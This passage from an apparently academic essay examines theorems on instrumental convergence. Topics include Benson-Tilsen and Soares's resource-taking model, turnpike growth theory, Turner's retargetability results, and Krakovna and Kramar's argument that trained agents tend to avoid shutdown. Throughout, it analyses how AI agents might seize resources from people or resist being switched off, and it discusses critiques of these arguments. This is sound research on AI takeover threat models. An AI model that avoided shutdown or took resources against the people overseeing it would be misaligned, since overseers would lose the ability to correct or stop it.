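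Suppose an agent makes bricks and is indifferent to a nearby forest. It can make 100 loads with the fuel it has, or 130 if it also burns wood from the forest. Cutting the wood takes an axe, which the agent still has afterwards. Every optimal plan then includes cutting wood. If the difference between the best and worst states of the forest were worth 20 loads of bricks to the agent, it would still cut wood, because the 30 extra loads would be worth more. If the difference were worth 40 loads, the theorem would not apply, and the agent's choice would depend on how much damage the cutting caused.

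The theorem also doesn't apply if the agent runs out of clay after 100 loads, since more fuel wouldn't help. In that case, Benson-Tilsen and Soares can show only that *some* optimal plan takes wood, because leaving the forest alone is also optimal.

When the conditions hold, the prediction is crisp and requires no assumption about how likely different goals are. Any optimal agent that is indifferent to the forest and could use the wood will take some. But the theorem guarantees only that the agent will take at least one action that produces resources, which could mean taking a single log rather than stripping the region bare.

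The case for stripping comes from an example called the Bit Universe. Every region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. The agent cares only about its own region, where all four bits are 0. If it leaves its neighbor's region alone, the best it can do is burn two of its own bits and use the energy to change the other two, ending with two 1s. If it burns all four of its neighbor's bits instead, it ends with four 1s.

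Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the other regions together have at least as many 0s as one region has bits, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of the bits in the region the agent doesn't care about. Under that condition, the agent can use nearly all of that region's energy. If the agent's own region began with three 1s and one 0, the agent would need only one bit from the neighboring region and would have no reason to burn the other three.

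An agent that cares about its neighbor's region also changes it, by burning the 0s there or turning them into 1s, so that at most one 0 remains. People living in the region who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would be unlikely to keep it.

### Conflict, trade and scruples

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that abundant resources would not necessarily lead powerful machines to leave people alone. An agent that can mine the asteroid belt may still have a use for the Earth. Each square meter of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square meter holds about a hundred million more in living matter. In their view, anyone who expects the agent to stay away has to argue that it would lose more than it gained by taking this energy.

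Taking resources might well use up more than they are worth, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. A cheap lunch must use only idle resources. If all the agent's machines have better work to do in the asteroid belt, none are idle and the theorem doesn't apply.

The definition also excludes most conflicts. We could add resistance to the rules, so that seizing a region destroys some of the agent's machines, but then the seizure would no longer be a cheap lunch. A war that destroyed ten of its machines and gained it a hundred might still be worthwhile to the agent, but this theorem doesn't prove that. The model also can't easily represent opponents who see an attack coming, form alliances or retaliate elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it handles other agents only if we assume the first agent can predict the results of its actions wherever the others live. They suggest competition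 between similarly powerful agents as a subject for future work.

Some critics argue that trade and cooperation are convergent goals too. The model allows for this, since the agent will trade as long as trading gets it more than any alternative. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think trading would be the best option only while the agent was not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. That is a judgment about what the agent would lose and gain by using force, which the theorem takes as given.

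An agent might also have a stake in leaving a region as it is. The inequality $u' > u + \Delta$ can still hold if the agent gives too little weight to what happens in the region, or if it values the gains elsewhere enormously. These conditions match the two kinds of severe misalignment that Thorstad thinks a dangerous agent would need. The theorem does not predict what an agent with a large $\Delta$ and modest gains will do.

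The model can't represent some scruples. Utility depends only on the final state of each region, so an agent can't object to how it got its wood. For example, a person who wouldn't rob a bank even if the bank fully recovered has a preference about the course of events, which no choice of $\Delta$ can represent.

### The turnpike

Even when resources are worth taking, we need to know how long an agent will keep accumulating them before it uses them for its goal. Economists have studied this question since the mid-twentieth century under the name *turnpike theory*, which Turner and colleagues cite as an earlier study of convergent behavior.

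Suppose an agent starts with one unit of good A, which doubles every period. Goods B and C grow by 50% every period. The agent can convert A into B or C, one for one, but conversion takes one period, during which the converted stock doesn't grow. Only the amounts of B and C after ten periods matter.

The agent has to decide when to convert. If it grows A for $k$ periods, converts, and then grows B or C for the remaining $9-k$, it ends with $2^k \times 1.5^{\,9-k}$ units.

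| Periods growing A | Periods growing B or C | Final units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 38 |
| 3 | 6 | 91 |
| 6 | 3 | 216 |
| 8 | 1 | 384 |
| 9 | 0 | 512 |

Each period of delay adds a third to the total, so the best plan is to grow A for nine periods and convert in the tenth. The agent can then divide the 512 units between B and C however it likes. An agent that wants only B, one that wants only C and one that wants equal amounts of both will all grow A for nine periods. An observer could predict those nine steps with certainty but would learn nothing about which of the three goals the agent had until the last step.

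The prediction depends on the agent always wanting more. An agent that wants 30 units of B and has no use for more can convert at once and be fully satisfied. Waiting is still never worse for any goal about the final amounts, provided the agent can throw away what it doesn't want. This is because A is the kind of all-purpose resource that Tarsney regards as an idealization.

The name "turnpike", an American word for a toll highway, comes from a 1958 book by the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow. They compared the fastest way to grow to a highway with a network of minor roads beside it, in a passage quoted in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020). If a journey is long enough, "it will always pay to get on to the turnpike", even if this adds distance at either end. On a short journey, the best route may go straight to the destination,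 as *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) illustrates.

The same effect appears if the agent starts with B, wants B, and can convert each resource into the other. Converting to A and back uses up two periods of growth, one for each conversion. Over four periods, this detour yields 4 units and staying with B yields about 5. Over five periods, the detour yields 8 and staying yields 7.6. Over ten, the detour yields 256 and staying yields 58. So with five or more periods to go, the agent will convert its B into A and later convert it back, even though it already has the resource it wants.

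### Radner's theorem

Radner (1961) proved a general result of this kind in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States*. He used John von Neumann's model of an economy, in which production processes turn stocks of goods into other stocks, with no inputs from outside. Doubling all the inputs doubles all the outputs. Such an economy has a maximum rate at which all the stocks can grow while keeping the same proportions, and the path that achieves it is called the *von Neumann path*.

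Radner considered a planner who judges each growth path only by the stocks at the end. Under certain conditions, every best path stays close to the von Neumann path except for a limited number of periods, and this limit doesn't depend on the length of the horizon. If the limit is 20 periods, a 50-period plan stays near the von Neumann path for at least 30 periods, and a 5,000-period plan for at least 4,980.

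The proof uses prices to measure how much growth a plan loses by leaving the von Neumann path. At suitable prices, the value of the stocks on the path grows by some factor $\alpha$ every period. In any period when a plan's stocks are far from the path's proportions, their value grows by a factor of at most $\delta\alpha$, where $\delta$ is a fixed number below 1. (In the example with goods A, B and C, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 3/4.) A plan that spends $n$ of its $T$ periods far from the path therefore finishes with stocks worth at most $\delta^n\alpha^T$ times their initial value.

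The planner could instead have moved onto the von Neumann path at the start and stayed there. That wastes some goods at the beginning, and it may leave the wrong mixture at the end, but the result is still worth at least $c\,\alpha^T$ times the initial value, for some fixed fraction $c$. A best plan must do at least as well, so

$$\delta^n \ge c, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad n \le \frac{\ln c}{\ln \delta}.$$

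The horizon $T$ has canceled out. If $\delta = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, the plan can spend at most 21 periods away from the path, however long the plan lasts.

The planner's goal affects $c$, so different goals can give different limits, but the von Neumann path depends only on the available methods of production. So over a long enough horizon, planners who want very different final stocks spend most of their time doing nearly the same thing.

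Radner names two conditions as the most restrictive. The first is that the planner's preferences over final stocks must be *homogeneous*, meaning roughly that they don't change with scale. This excludes the agent that wants only 30 units of B. The second is that no other direction of growth can be as profitable as the von Neumann path at the equilibrium prices.

Later work relaxed the requirement for a single, fixed path. *Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie, 1976) proves turnpike theorems for a model that changes over time, without requiring an optimal balanced path to exist. *A Twisted Turnpike* (Keeler, 1970) also studies how much of the theory still holds when production possibilities vary. In our example, suppose the agent knows that after five periods A will grow by only a fifth per period. It will then grow A for five periods, convert in the sixth and finish with 162 units. We can still predict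 the first five steps without knowing the goal, but the agent's behavior reveals the goal four periods earlier than before.

### When the goal shows earlier

Impatience can also make the agent convert A to B sooner. Suppose the agent can use up its stock of B in any period, and a unit used $t$ periods from now counts for $\gamma^t$. Growing A for one more period doubles the stock but multiplies the value of each unit by $\gamma$, so waiting is worthwhile only if $2\gamma > 1$. With $\gamma = 0.6$, waiting until the tenth period is worth 3.1 and converting at once is worth 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.4$, waiting is worth 0.05 and converting at once is worth 0.4, so the agent converts immediately and its first step reveals its goal. The first general turnpike theorems for models with many goods and discounting required $\gamma$ to be close to 1, and Turner and colleagues' conjecture also concerns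 that case.

Goals about the path itself cause a different problem. Faulwasser and Grüne describe a fishery that can sustain a fish density of up to 5. The manager chooses a fishing rate to minimize total cost, net of the value of the catch, over the period. They solve the problem for starting densities of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, with a slightly different horizon for each. In every case, the best plan is to bring the density to 2.75, hold it there for a while, and fish as hard as possible at the end.

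This is a turnpike, but its location depends on the manager's goal. If we raise the cost of fishing in the formula from 2 to 3, the density the manager maintains rises from 2.75 to 3. An observer who doesn't know the goal could predict that the density will settle, but not at what level. In the growth example, all the goals share one turnpike because they depend only on what happens at the end. An agent trying to maximize its stock of B in the worst period would convert everything at once.

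The fastest-growing resource can be a poor choice if rivals might seize it. Suppose that in each period the agent grows A, rivals seize the whole stock with probability $q$, while B and C are safe. The expected growth factor for A falls from 2 to $2(1-q)$, which is below 1.5 if $q$ is more than a quarter. With $q = 0.3$, growing A for nine periods gives an expected 21 units, compared with 38 from converting at once. An agent that needs only one unit of B would convert at once if there were any risk.

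Finally, several ways to grow may be equally fast. Suppose another good, D, also doubles every period and converts into B or C one for one. Then an optimal agent might hold A, D or any mixture, and we can predict only that it will hold something that doubles. *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model* (McKenzie, 1963) generalizes Radner's result in this way, proving convergence to a whole set of production plans that contains the von Neumann path. Panek's *multilane turnpike and limit technology* describes such a set as a turnpike with several lanes. In his model, an optimal growth process that reaches the turnpike stays on it, except possibly in the last period.

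If resources convert into final goods at different rates, an agent's first choice of resource can reveal its goal. Suppose A converts fully into B but only at half value into C, while D converts fully into C but only at half value into B. An agent that can start with one unit of either A or D will choose A if it wants B and D if it wants C, however long the horizon. If D grew by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2, both agents would choose A once the horizon reached fifteen periods. Over ten periods, the agent that wants C still does better with D, getting 323 units instead of 256.

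## Imperfect agents, trained agents and stronger optimization

The theorems so far assume that an agent always chooses the best available plan. But trained agents make mistakes, so a tendency that holds for perfect planners might not hold for them.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument requires an agent whose choices we could redirect by changing some setting, such as its goal, but doesn't require the agent to choose optimally.

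### Retargetable decisions

Suppose a robot carries a vase to a location stored in its memory. We can redirect it by changing a few bits of that memory. But no small change to a ball rolling into a valley will make it come to rest in the next valley.

To make this precise, let $\theta$ be the setting, and let $f(A\mid\theta)$ and $f(B\mid\theta)$ be the probabilities that the agent chooses an outcome from set $A$ or from set $B$. The agent's decision procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if some permutation turns every setting that favors $A$ into one that favors $B$. It is *$n$-retargetable* if $n$ permutations do this, all the new settings are ones the agent could really have, and no two of them coincide. Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem is that every orbit then satisfies

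$$\#\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') > f(A\mid\theta')\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') < f(A\mid\theta')\}.$$

This is the earlier definition of "most" with a factor of $n$ added. Settings that favor neither set don't count for either side. The proof is the earlier pairing argument with $n$ partners instead of one.

The setting doesn't have to be a goal. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a dial with six positions controls whether Pac-Man dies immediately or ends up with a cherry or an apple. Position 1 leads to death and the other five lead to survival. Swapping position 1 with each of the others gives five permutations, which map the one position that leads to death to five that lead to survival. A player that always chooses death, whatever the dial's position, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

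### Satisficers

A *satisficer* picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and anything worth at least 3 is good enough, so two outcomes always qualify. If death is worth 0, both qualifying outcomes are fruits, and the satisficer always survives. If death is worth 5 or 10, the satisficer chooses between death and one fruit, and survives half the time.

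The table compares the satisficer with three other ways of choosing. Each of the three values for death covers two of the six permutations.

| How the agent chooses | Survives if death is worth 10 | If 5 | If 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best outcome | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| At random among good-enough outcomes | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| At random among all outcomes | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
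| The worst outcome | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

Turner and Tadepalli say that two thirds of the permutations strictly favor survival, for satisficers as well as optimizers. Their own figures show that only one third do, and the rest are ties. The theorem still holds, because no permutation favors death.

They prove the same tendency for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided that the larger set contains $n$ copies of the smaller one and the swaps leave the full list of options unchanged. This covers agents that usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes, agents that try a few options at random and take the best, and even agents that choose the worst option.

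The averages in the last column are equal because, under any rule that depends only on utilities, swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps their chances of being chosen. Every outcome therefore has the same average probability over all the permutations. If the agent can bring about shutdown or any of $k$ other outcomes for certain, the average probability of avoiding shutdown is $k/(k+1)$ for all such rules. An observer who gave every permutation equal weight would make the same forecast for a perfect optimizer as for an agent that chose uniformly at random.

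The optimizer's behavior still depends more on its goal than the satisficer's does. Suppose there are 99 outcomes besides shutdown. An optimizer always avoids shutdown under 99 percent of the permutations and always chooses it under the rest. A satisficer that finds 50 of the 100 outcomes good enough has at most a 2 percent chance of choosing shutdown under any permutation, so we can predict that it will very likely avoid shutdown without knowing its goal.

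This result depends on the satisficer being equally likely to choose any acceptable option. An agent might instead take the first acceptable option it finds, as a person looking for a flat usually does. Such an agent favors plans that are easy to find, and switching itself off may be one of the easiest. Its choice then depends on more than expected utility, so the general result doesn't cover it.

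### Choosing outcomes and choosing actions

An agent that picks an outcome at random still needs the skill to bring it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man player that moves at random will soon run into a ghost.

They illustrate the difference with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. At the start, an agent playing the game can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose it will die unless it goes down. If the agent cares only about the immediate reward for each action, it will choose a fatal action in four fifths of the permutations of those rewards. If it can plan for later outcomes, most reward functions favor going down, because nearly all the outcomes it could reach come after that move. The same counting argument therefore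 implies that the first agent will probably die and the second will probably survive.

Although the definition of retargetability doesn't mention competence, an agent may need competence to be retargetable toward distant outcomes. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of the game. Rewarding items in other rooms can't change that, because DQN never finds them. But if an algorithm can reach a sword in another room, and stays in the first room only because the key there has a higher reward, swapping the two rewards will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable in this sense. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for exploration, to be much more retargetable than DQN in this game.

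### Goals that fit the training record

Even if mistakes don't matter, we still need a reason to think that a trained agent's goal resembles a random draw. Thorstad criticizes the theorem of Turner and colleagues partly because it doesn't model how an agent learns values. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to fill part of this gap.

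They start with the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is the best one in every state it visited during training. CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin, shows why the set can contain several goals. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" lead to the same moves. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

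Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal from this set, with every goal equally likely. They put the agent in a state it never visited in training. It can shut down, which leads to a final state whose reward it collects once, or it can do something else. Rewards are never negative, and the agent can't return to any state it visited in training.

Because all the reachable states are new, we can swap their rewards without changing which actions were best during training. The swapped goal is therefore in the set too. Now take any other reachable state that the agent could keep returning to, and let $V$ be the discounted number of visits it could make. If the agent is patient enough, $V$ is greater than 1. Suppose shutdown is the best choice under the original goal. Then

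$$r_{\text{off}} \;\ge\; V\, r_{\text{other}},$$

so the shutdown state must have the higher reward of the two (setting aside the case where both are zero). If we swap the two rewards, the agent can collect the higher one $V$ times by staying on, or the lower one once by shutting down, so shutdown is no longer best. With $n$ such states there are $n$ different swaps, and avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in the set.

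The real share can be much higher, because the model lets the agent collect the shutdown reward only once. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent can move directly to any of $n$ other states and stay there for good, so that $V = 10$. If rewards are independent uniform draws, the probability that shutdown is optimal depends heavily on how we model rewards:

| Other places to stay ($n$) | Shutdown pays on every step | Pays once, rewards from 0 to 1 | Pays once, rewards from −1 to 1 |
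|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.2% |

In the middle column, staying on can never hurt the agent, so it has little reason to stop. In the last column, shutdown can let the agent avoid a future it dislikes. The theorem rules this out by assuming nonnegative rewards. When there are few alternatives, the prediction is crisp largely because of this assumption.

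The assumption that no state from training is reachable is also very restrictive. A warehouse robot that wanders into an unfamiliar corridor can usually go back to the warehouse. We can predict that it will try to return if we know it learned to value stacking boxes there, but that prediction depends on knowing its goal. If the robot practised shutting down during training, shutdown isn't a new state, and its learned goal has to be consistent with what it did in training.

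Equal probability is the hardest assumption to defend. It treats each new state's reward as a separate draw that training hasn't influenced. But when the coin moved, the CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level rather than behaving as if it had drawn new rewards, because it had learned something general that also applied to new levels. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among their simplifying assumptions and would like later work to relax it.

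In his 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that the more capable systems are, and the more varied their training, the less room they have to misunderstand their goals. He discusses two very simple agents. One was trained to open chests but learned to collect keys instead, and the other learned to cut down trees so fast that it deforested new environments. When he asked the language model GPT-4o about collecting keys without opening the chests, it replied that this would defeat the purpose of the game.

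That reply is evidence that the model understands the mistake. But the training-compatible set concerns an agent's goals, and an agent can understand what its designers wanted while aiming at something else. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that no known case of a misgeneralized goal comes close to the kind of misalignment that would lead an agent to disempower humanity. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't provide such a case either, since it concerns only shutdown.

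### Turner's second thoughts

Turner later criticized his own approach. In 2022, he argued that it is usually a mistake to treat the reward function as the goal of an agent trained by policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust a network directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may never represent the button, let alone want someone to press it. If it later learns about the button, it may realize that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing up trash. If the robot cares about clearing up trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone. This is Bostrom's point that agents have a reason to keep their present goals, so Turner's argument against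 reward as a goal relies on instrumental convergence.

Turner also thought that theorems about algorithms eventually reaching an optimal policy have little relevance in practice. Some hold only if the agent tries every action in every state, and a robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. He compared training with evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes but didn't produce animals that care only about that.

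Critics replied that training can produce a network that runs its own search for reward, even if the outer training method does not. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had overlooked language models, which learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning might then strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He now considers how often this happens an empirical question.

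In an online exchange with Turner, Richard Ngo argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and need infinite computing power, and that studying such policies was more likely to mislead than to help. He pointed out that he knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft, yet could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, a program trained to play it. Turner answered that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start, much as a physicist might begin by treating a cow as a sphere.

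Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about utility functions inside a planning agent, defined over the agent's own picture of the world, but not about optimal policies for a reward function. Elsewhere he wrote that the idea of AI systems as reward maximizers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking.

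The proofs still hold, but this changes what we need to know before we can use them. If an agent plans toward an internal goal, we can ask what would happen if we permuted that goal. We then need evidence that training produces such agents and evidence about which goals it gives them. Permuting the training rewards won't necessarily permute the goals in the same way.

We can sometimes avoid asking about internal goals by treating the whole training process as the decision procedure and the reward function as a setting we can change. We can then test whether training is retargetable by changing the reward. If a simulated robot learns to run right, and learns to run left when we reverse the reward, training is retargetable in that respect. A system that only imitates recorded behavior has no reward function to change, so we can't use this version of the argument to predict what it will do.

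### When stronger optimization helps prediction

Bostrom expected convergence to become a better guide to behavior as agents become more intelligent. We can test this with an agent that makes fewer mistakes as a number $T$, its *temperature*, falls. It chooses between options $a$ and $b$ with odds that depend on how much better one is than the other:

$$\frac{\Pr(a)}{\Pr(b)} = e^{(V_a - V_b)/T}.$$

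The effect depends on whether different goals favor the same option. In Tarsney's example of near-absolute power, the powerful position was worth at least 0.19 more than the weaker one to every possible agent. But with shutdown and nine other final outcomes, different permutations favor different outcomes.

| Temperature | Takes near-absolute power | Avoids shutdown, averaged over permutations |
|---|---|---|
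| 1 | At least 55% | 90% |
| 0.1 | At least 87% | 90% |
| 0.05 | At least 98% | 90% |
| 0.02 | At least 99.99% | 90% |

Stronger optimization turns a weak tendency into crisp behavior when all the goals agree. When they disagree, it makes the agent's choice depend more reliably on a goal the observer doesn't know. For example, a hot agent in the last column might choose shutdown by accident, but a cold one chooses it only if shutdown best satisfies its goal.

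The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that highly optimized agents drop *dominated* options, those that are worse by the agent's own standards than another available option. If we can see that an option is dominated, an agent more capable than we are can presumably see it too. For example, we can't predict how a grandmaster will open a game of chess, but we can be confident that she won't let a beginner checkmate her in two moves.

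Turner made a similar argument about shutdown in his exchange with Ngo. People can usually think of something that serves a randomly drawn goal better than dying, so a more capable agent should be able to as well, even if its plan is far from optimal.

Such predictions are mostly about what an agent won't do, and they require us to know that an option is worse by the agent's standards. We are confident about the grandmaster because we assume she wants to win. When we don't know the goal, we can safely rule out only options that are worse for nearly every goal the agent might have, such as throwing away fuel it could have kept without giving anything up.

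Greater foresight can also widen the range of goals that favor the same action. In Krakovna and Kramar's proof, another state counts against shutdown only if the agent's discounted visits to it exceed 1. Suppose a robot faces a long corridor with one room at every step and can stay in any room forever. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$, only the first room counts, so the theorem guarantees that avoiding shutdown is optimal for half of the goals. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first 22 rooms count and the guarantee rises to 96 percent. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 459 rooms count and it rises to 99.8 percent. A longer horizon also gives an agent more reason to take the turnpike.

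Skill can have the same effect as patience. Turner imagines an agent in the video game Minecraft that gets a reward for reaching one part of an enormous map. An unskilled agent would wander near where it started, no matter where the reward was. Most places on the map are far away, so for most destinations a skilled agent would begin by taming a horse and finding the Nether, a region where each step covers eight times the normal distance. An observer who didn't know the destination could then predict the skilled agent's early actions.

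### When it makes prediction harder

Sometimes agents use general-purpose means because they can't reliably identify the right specialized ones. Suppose a repair robot can take a wrench, a saw or a multi-tool to its next job. The right specialized tool does the whole job, the wrong one does nothing, and the multi-tool always does 80 percent of the work. If the robot can identify the right specialized tool with probability $q$, it will complete a fraction $q$ of the work on average by taking the one it thinks is right, so it should take the multi-tool whenever $q$ is below 0.8.

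A robot with poor foresight will take the multi-tool to every job, so an observer can confidently predict its choice. Once its foresight is good enough, it will take the wrench to some jobs and the saw to others. Stronger optimization has made its behavior more exact, but less predictable to an observer who doesn't know what job it is trying to do.

Spare resources work in a similar way. Suppose a machine needs electricity to complete a task, each power source fails independently 10 percent of the time, and each additional source lowers the machine's chance of success by half a percentage point because it takes time to set up. A second source reduces the risk of losing power from 10 percent to 1 percent, and a third reduces it to 0.1 percent, so both are worth having. A fourth would reduce the risk by only 0.09 percentage points, so the machine stops at three. If the machine learns to maintain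 a source so well that the source fails only 0.1 percent of the time, it will need just one.

A more capable machine might also find easier ways to set up spare sources, in which case it would acquire more of them. Greater capability can reduce both the need for resources and the effort of getting them, and we can't say which effect is larger without studying the case.

More capable agents can also reach the same end in more ways. A machine that can draw power from only one socket has a strong reason to protect it, but one that can use any of ten equally good sources has less reason to protect each of them. An observer who knows nothing else has a one-in-ten chance of guessing which source the second machine will use. The observer might still be almost certain that it will keep itself powered, so crispness again depends on describing the behavior broadly.

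A better optimizer responds to smaller differences between the means to its goals. A careless investor who can't tell two good funds apart might choose the better-known one, while a careful investor will notice that one suits her plans slightly better and choose that. The careful investor's choice therefore reveals something about her plans, as the choice between resources A and D did in the turnpike example.

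So optimization sharpens behavior toward means that remain best for almost every goal as the agent improves. Near-absolute power and transport that makes every distant place easier to reach are examples. The claim fails for means that mainly compensate for poor foresight or unreliable equipment. We can't tell which kind a means is by counting the goals that favor it at one level of ability.

### What broad competence requires

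*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. In this result, greater competence does lead to a sharper conclusion, but about what the agent knows.

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards, and the agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as "fix the machine or find an engineer". A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and the number of subgoals is its *depth*. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. The agent doesn't need consistent preferences of its own, and its design and training don't matter.

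Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in some state leads to some next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The algorithm gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and observes which one it chooses. For example, suppose an agent must bet either that a wheel will land on red at most $k$ times in 100 spins or that it will do so more than $k$ times. If the agent bets well and switches sides when $k$ is about 30, we can infer that the probability of red is about 0.3, even if the agent never calculates a probability.

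For a transition with probability 1/2, the greatest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it maintains the same success rate on very long tasks. In experiments, the average error in the recovered models fell as agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem suggests. The method also recovered accurate models from agents that badly violated its assumption about competence.

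The information in the agent's policy about what its actions will cause therefore becomes crisp. This information serves many goals, so it resembles a convergent means, but the theorem doesn't imply that an agent will make an effort to gather it. The agent may have acquired it in training without seeking it. The agent also doesn't have to store it as a separate model or consult it when planning.

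The model can also be inaccurate for rare events. With a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10 percent, a transition with probability 0.001 could have an error of nearly 0.005, almost five times its probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that is optimal only at goals about the next step. Recovering a model therefore depends on the agent looking further ahead, as keeping options open does.

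Richens and colleagues contrast their method with two more familiar kinds of inference. Planning uses a model of the world and a goal to work out what to do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses an agent's behavior and a model of the world to infer the agent's goal. Their method uses the agent's behavior and the goals it has received to infer its model of the world. It therefore doesn't help an observer who sees the behavior but doesn't know the goal, which is the situation instrumental convergence is supposed to address.

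The original theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state of the environment and that its policy is deterministic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond these conditions and proves that less general agents already contain enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues also require that the agent be able to reach every state from every other. That rules out absorbing states, so their theorem doesn't cover environments in which shutdown is permanent.

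## Agents with no definite terminal goal

Suppose an agent has one definite but unknown goal, and 99 of 100 equally likely goals favor staying switched on. An observer can then be 99 percent confident that the agent will stay on. If the agent's goal is instead indeterminate among the same 100, no hidden fact makes one of them its real goal, so the 99 percent isn't the probability of anything about this agent. Its behavior depends on how it chooses when those goals conflict.

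### What all the utility functions recommend

We can represent such an agent by a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions instead of a single one. Action $a$ is *unanimously at least as good* as action $b$ if

$$EU_u(a) \ge EU_u(b) \quad\text{for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

If some of the functions rank $a$ higher and others rank $b$ higher, the set leaves the two options unranked. This is different from a tie, which any small bonus to one option would break. Someone torn between becoming a surgeon and becoming a violinist may still be torn if surgeons' salaries rise slightly.

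A set of utility functions can represent gaps in an agent's preferences but not cycles. To represent the preferences of the traveller who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago, every function in the set would have to rank the cities in a cycle, and no function can.

Some of the earlier results apply to these agents. When Tarsney's interiority condition holds, every function that isn't indifferent among all outcomes favors the more powerful position, so any set of such functions favors it unanimously. In the turnpike example, an agent torn between wanting good B, wanting good C and wanting equal amounts of both will still grow A for nine periods, because that is the best plan for all three goals, which differ only in what A should be converted into.

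Results about majorities don't carry over in the same way. If 99 functions rank staying on above shutdown and one ranks shutdown higher, the set as a whole ranks neither option above the other, just as it would if the functions were split 50 to 50.

Gaps also give an agent less reason to become consistent than Omohundro's argument about cycles suggests. Suppose the would-be surgeon has a place at medical school and a small grant. She swaps both for a place at a conservatory, and later swaps that for the medical school place without the grant. Neither swap is worse according to all of her utility functions, yet she ends up with something that they all rank below what she started with. She can prevent this by never accepting anything that they all rank below an option she has already turned down. To follow that rule, she has to remember her past choices, but she doesn't have to decide which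 career is better.

### The price of waiting

Suppose an agent has three utility functions over three possible outcomes. Each function gives 1 to a different outcome and 0 to the other two. The agent can settle on the first outcome now, or keep all three open and choose later with a penalty of $c$. For each function, we score an option by the best outcome it leaves available.

| Option | Function favoring outcome 1 | Favoring outcome 2 | Favoring outcome 3 |
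|---|---|---|---|
| Settle on outcome 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep all three open, free | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep all three open, at cost $c$ | $1-c$ | $1-c$ | $1-c$ |

If waiting carries no penalty, all three functions rank it at least as high as settling. With a penalty of even 0.01, the first function ranks settling higher, while the other two still rank waiting higher. The functions disagree in this way for any penalty between 0 and 1, so the set doesn't rank the two options. Even an observer who knew all three functions couldn't say whether the agent would accept a penalty of 0.01 to keep its options open.

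Now compare an agent that expects to discover its tastes. It thinks each of the three functions has a probability of 1/3 of turning out to be its own. If it settles now, it has a one-in-three chance of getting what it wants, which is worth 1/3. If it waits, it will know what to choose, which is worth $1-c$. So it will wait whenever

$$1-c > \tfrac{1}{3}, \quad\text{that is, when } c < \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

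With ten outcomes and ten such functions, it would pay up to 0.9, and with a hundred, up to 0.99.

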